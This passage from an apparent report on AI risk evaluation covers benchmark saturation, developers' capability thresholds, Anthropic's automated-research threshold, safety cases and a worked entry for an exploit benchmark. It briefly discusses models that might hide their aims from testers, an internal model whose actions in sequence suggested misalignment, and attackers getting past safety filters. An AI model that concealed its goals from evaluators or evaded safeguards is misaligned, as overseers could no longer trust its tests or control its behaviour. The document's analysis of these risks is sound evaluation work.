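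Safeguards are missing too, because the researchers assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of. They suggest adding another factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That factor should apply only to the extra harm from AI, since attackers who are refused can still attack without it. In the invented example, AI adds about $5.5 million a year. If only one attacker in ten could get past the safeguards, the total would be roughly

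$4.0 million + 0.1 × $5.5 million ≈ $4.6 million

Safeguard tests could help estimate this factor, although an attack success rate per request isn't the same as the share of attackers who eventually succeed.

Murray and colleagues answer the charge of false precision by arguing that explicit numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", which a verbal rating of "high" or "medium" does not. Their appendix supports this, since a critic can find and dispute a step like the following only because they published the arithmetic. To estimate how many attacks a gang attempts each year, they start with records that suggest three or four successful attacks per person. They multiply by ten for a ten-person gang and assume a 10% success rate, which gives 350 attempts. But some of those records count victims per "affiliate" of a ransomware service, and elsewhere the appendix defines an affiliate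 as a whole gang. On that definition, the answer would be 35. Two criminal convictions suggest four to six attacks a year for one person, so 350 may still be closer, and the researchers settled on 200 after weighing other evidence.

This is a convincing reason to publish the working, but it does less to justify the total. The pilot's most useful result was that experts disagreed about whether competition puzzles reveal much about real attacks. Averaging their estimates hides that disagreement, so a published total should come with each expert's estimate and reasons.

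Biology would be a harder test of the method. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have no equivalent of the cyber incident databases and must reason about events that have never happened. It recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefense on the panels, and training participants to judge their own uncertainty. Forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish Active Site's laboratory trial, and the outcome of a planned experiment is much easier to predict than the number of people who will attempt an attack.

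Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and suggest using the results to compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Even the direction of change can be unreliable, since the espionage estimate may have moved the wrong way because of how the simulated experts set their ranges. Comparing two mitigations within one scenario, using the same experts, is safer because many of the errors affect both estimates. Setting an absolute limit on expected harm is the riskiest use, because estimates from human and simulated experts differ tenfold and a regulator could approve a model on one set and reject it on the other.

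## Using scores in decisions and reporting their limits

Developers usually describe a capability that would be dangerous, choose tests that stand in for it, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that seems to have it. They call this description a capability threshold. Few developers set a limit on expected harm itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for people much like the novice in the virus example. A model crosses it if the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A separate threshold covers well-funded teams developing new weapons, which a model crosses if it can replace a world-leading specialist. An exam in ordinary laboratory virology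 is relevant to the first threshold but nearly useless for judging whether a model crosses the second.

Neither definition mentions a score. Someone still has to decide which tests count and what result should cause concern.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Suppose that one new model in five could help the novice, and that 95% of these dangerous models score above a chosen cutoff on a virology exam. Suppose also that 30% of the harmless models score above it, because they know the facts but can't turn them into useful advice. The table shows how likely a model is to be dangerous, given its result.

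| Exam | After a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2% | 44% |
| Poor elicitation makes 30% of dangerous models score low | 10% | 37% |
| Saturated: 99% of dangerous models and 97% of harmless ones score high | 8%, but hardly any model gets one | 20% |

The exam as described is good at ruling out danger, since a low score cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2%. It is much worse at confirming danger, because even a model with a high score is more likely to be harmless than dangerous. Poor elicitation makes a low score less reassuring. Once the exam is saturated, nearly every model gets a high score, and a high score leaves the chance at 20%. The developer then loses an easy way to rule out danger, and the high scores don't show that any model is dangerous.

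The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

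Saturation is common even among new tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including about 43% of those less than two years old. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, describes the company as still rating the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated.

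Showing that a model is dangerous takes a test so close to the real harm that a harmless model would fail it. Trials with human participants come closest, but they are slow and expensive. A model can therefore go months with exam scores too high to rule out danger but no direct evidence that it helps anyone do harm. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in roughly this position. It scored far above the expert average in virology, but biologists using it still couldn't write a complete plan. Strong safeguards are the cautious choice for such a model, although they lead it to refuse more legitimate requests.

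### Fixed scores and judgement in three frameworks

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A written description for each threat | "High" and "Critical" capability | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Role of fixed scores | The policy names no deciding test in advance | Preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold | "Alert thresholds" on early-warning tests flag that a model may be close |
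| Further evidence | Risk reports that argue the case for each threat | "Deep dives", such as expert attacks or laboratory studies | Safety cases |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed scores to decide when to look more closely. Anthropic leaves more to judgement because, according to its policy, AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. At all three companies, people make the final decision.

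Outsiders can check whether a model reached a fixed score, and a company under commercial pressure can't quietly reinterpret it. But a fixed score can go out of date quickly, as Cybench did within months of SaferAI's risk study. A company can adapt its judgement to new evidence, but outsiders find judgement harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide whether each developer's argument is adequate. For now, its own executives decide, although they must share the report with the board and an independent trust, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted final version.

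Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few of METR's own tests. The scores were not enough to show what the model could do in the company's daily work, so METR also needed someone to explain this. METR called the assessment preliminary.

### A threshold met by expectation

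Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it includes a number. A company can meet it with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing normally make a model's "effective scale" nine times larger in a year, it would become 81 times larger (9 × 9), not 18.

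In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a less definite answer, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

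METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

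On the same day, METR published a broader assessment, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also warned that the speed-up might be limited to tasks a computer can mark, or might look larger than it was because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress.

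A cutoff of exactly two is near the middle of METR's range, so whether Anthropic falls above or below it can depend on the choice of analysis. Informed readers also disagreed, and METR's Ajeya Cotra read the new assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In a system card dated the previous day, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card covered one model and the filing covered the direction of the company's research.

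The policy allows this, since it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work that produced the better model, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen the way they can rerun a test. The filing doesn't identify the future models, or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave the public with little of the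 evidence behind the conclusion.

Anthropic doesn't have to stop when a model meets the threshold, but it plans to take measures such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and has significant redactions. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but commits to them only under certain conditions. For example, it promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument.

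### European and US guidance

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. They must match their elicitation to what a real attacker could manage and reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities. They must also estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, define measurable levels of risk, and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The code covers much more of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk than a benchmark does. But each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so two signatories could get the same result and make different decisions.

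NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks is voluntary and narrower. It advises evaluators to decide what a test is for before choosing a benchmark, share details of how they ran it, and qualify their claims. It doesn't set a score that should stop a release. Constantin reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking advanced models. Because the process is classified, outside researchers can't check whether the results support the government's conclusions.

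### Reporting what a score leaves out

The simplest improvement is to state more carefully what a score shows. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of AI evaluations ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as she learned to do with biology papers. Naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so a multiple-choice test is evidence of a different ability from recall. Likewise, a model that finds errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to work out why a novice's experiment failed.

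Benchmark designers can answer part of the second question in advance by listing the risks their test doesn't cover. Only about a third of the safety benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues did this. BenchRisk, an open-source project from 2025, goes further by keeping a register of ways a benchmark can mislead its users. Its designers studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 possible failures and 196 ways to make them less likely or less serious. They also scored each benchmark on how comprehensive, understandable, consistent, correct and long-lasting it was. Every benchmark had a significant weakness in at least one of these areas.

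BenchRisk's register of 57 failures is more useful than its scores. A benchmark designer can go through the failures one by one and fix some of them, while a buyer who sees only that one benchmark outscores another is relying on totals that add unlike things together. BenchRisk rates the benchmark, not the model, so a model can still get alarming results on a trustworthy benchmark.

For chemical and biological tests, a 2025 standard called STREAM sets out what developers should disclose, including how the test relates to a threat, how testers elicited and marked the answers, how people perform on the same test, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. STREAM draws on consultation with 23 experts and includes a three-page template. A developer could complete the template for a test that has little to do with the threat, but a reader would have enough information to notice.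 Some details would help an attacker, so a public report can't always include everything.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It works back from that conclusion to the evidence, so it includes a benchmark score only where the score supports a specific claim. Anthropic organises the misalignment section of its August risk report in much this way, with eight main claims and a list of limitations. No benchmark could establish one of those claims, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

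Another claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to Anthropic. Four supporting claims draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and Anthropic's tests of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But if models had learned to hide their aims from testers, both the record of earlier models and the latest tests could be wrong. Anthropic sets out the claims separately, so a critic can identify exactly which ones this objection affects.

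Outside reviewers have used this structure to reject a conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion.

Safety cases also depend on facts unrelated to a model's ability. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and revised its February verdict for the worse. Testers attacking the public product could not have found the gap, because the classifiers were on there. A safety case can include the claim that the classifiers cover every route to the model, and an auditor can check it.

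The main weakness of safety cases is that developers usually write them about their own products. An explicit risk model can help by putting numbers on words such as "unlikely".

#### Qualitative evaluation

Some evaluators think even a perfect benchmark would be incomplete, because a score doesn't show how a result came about or when it would change. Their clearest example is OpenAI's run of ExploitGym, where investigators had to learn what happened from messages and transcripts. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that, during internal use, a new model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not shown. Some of its actions looked harmless individually but suggested misalignment when staff read them in sequence.

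Qualitative evaluation collects this kind of evidence through interviews, observation and close reading. For example, researchers in a laboratory trial could ask participants why they ignored correct advice, to learn whether a better model or better user training would raise uplift. The method is slow, and two investigators can read the same transcript differently. It also can't show whether a model complies with 1% or 3% of harmful requests. It works best alongside scores, particularly when a result is surprising or a decision depends on why a model failed.

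### Evidence that reporting changes decisions

The best evidence comes from individual cases. OpenAI updated GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's separate results for each variant exposed a weakness. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the test conditions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. After reviewing the February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

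Other decisions are harder to attribute to better reporting. Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published its review, but it had already warned on 2 November that it might be about to meet it. At the end of November, it paused general releases of new advanced models for a reason much broader than one test result, which was to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

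Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing the choices of decision-makers who are given only a score with the choices of those given the same score and its limits. The volunteers' answers about Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard suggest that publishing the limits may not be enough.

### A worked entry for one score

In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each attack result together with the model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. When these details were missing, they kept only a narrower claim. The entry below applies the same idea to GPT-5.5's main score on ExploitGym.

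| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%) |
| Threat | An attacker who knows about a software flaw uses AI to turn it into a working attack |
| Measurement | Whether an agent, given a description of a real flaw and an input that triggers it, can run code without permission |
| Conditions | One two-hour attempt per task, with OpenAI's filters and the target's usual defences off |
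| Marking | The agent retrieves a hidden flag, and an AI judge checks that it used the assigned flaw. Two such judges agreed with human experts on 58 and 56 of 58 runs |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of about 11% to 16%, if the tasks resemble a random sample of similar flaws |
| Other results for the same model | 210 tasks if any flaw counts; 21 of the 120 with defences on; none with the default filters on |
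| Known problems | The designers think 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, so the score is about 19–22% of the possible ones. Agents can work out the flags without attacking anything |
| Not tested | Finding the flaw, choosing a victim, deceiving people, avoiding investigators, larger budgets, and attempts to get around the filters |
| Supported claim | Without filters, GPT-5.5 can build working attacks on some real flaws in undefended software |
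| Unsupported claims | GPT-5.5 can't attack defended systems; the filters make it safe; attackers would succeed 13.4% of the time |
| Reason to retest | A new model version, new filters, better tools or a larger computing budget |

A developer deciding whether GPT-5.5 needs filters against hacking can conclude from this score that the model has the capability, and could do so even if the true figure were 60 tasks instead of 120. A developer who wants to release the model without filters has to rule out serious harm. The entry doesn't support that conclusion, because the agent sometimes succeeded even with the target's defences on.
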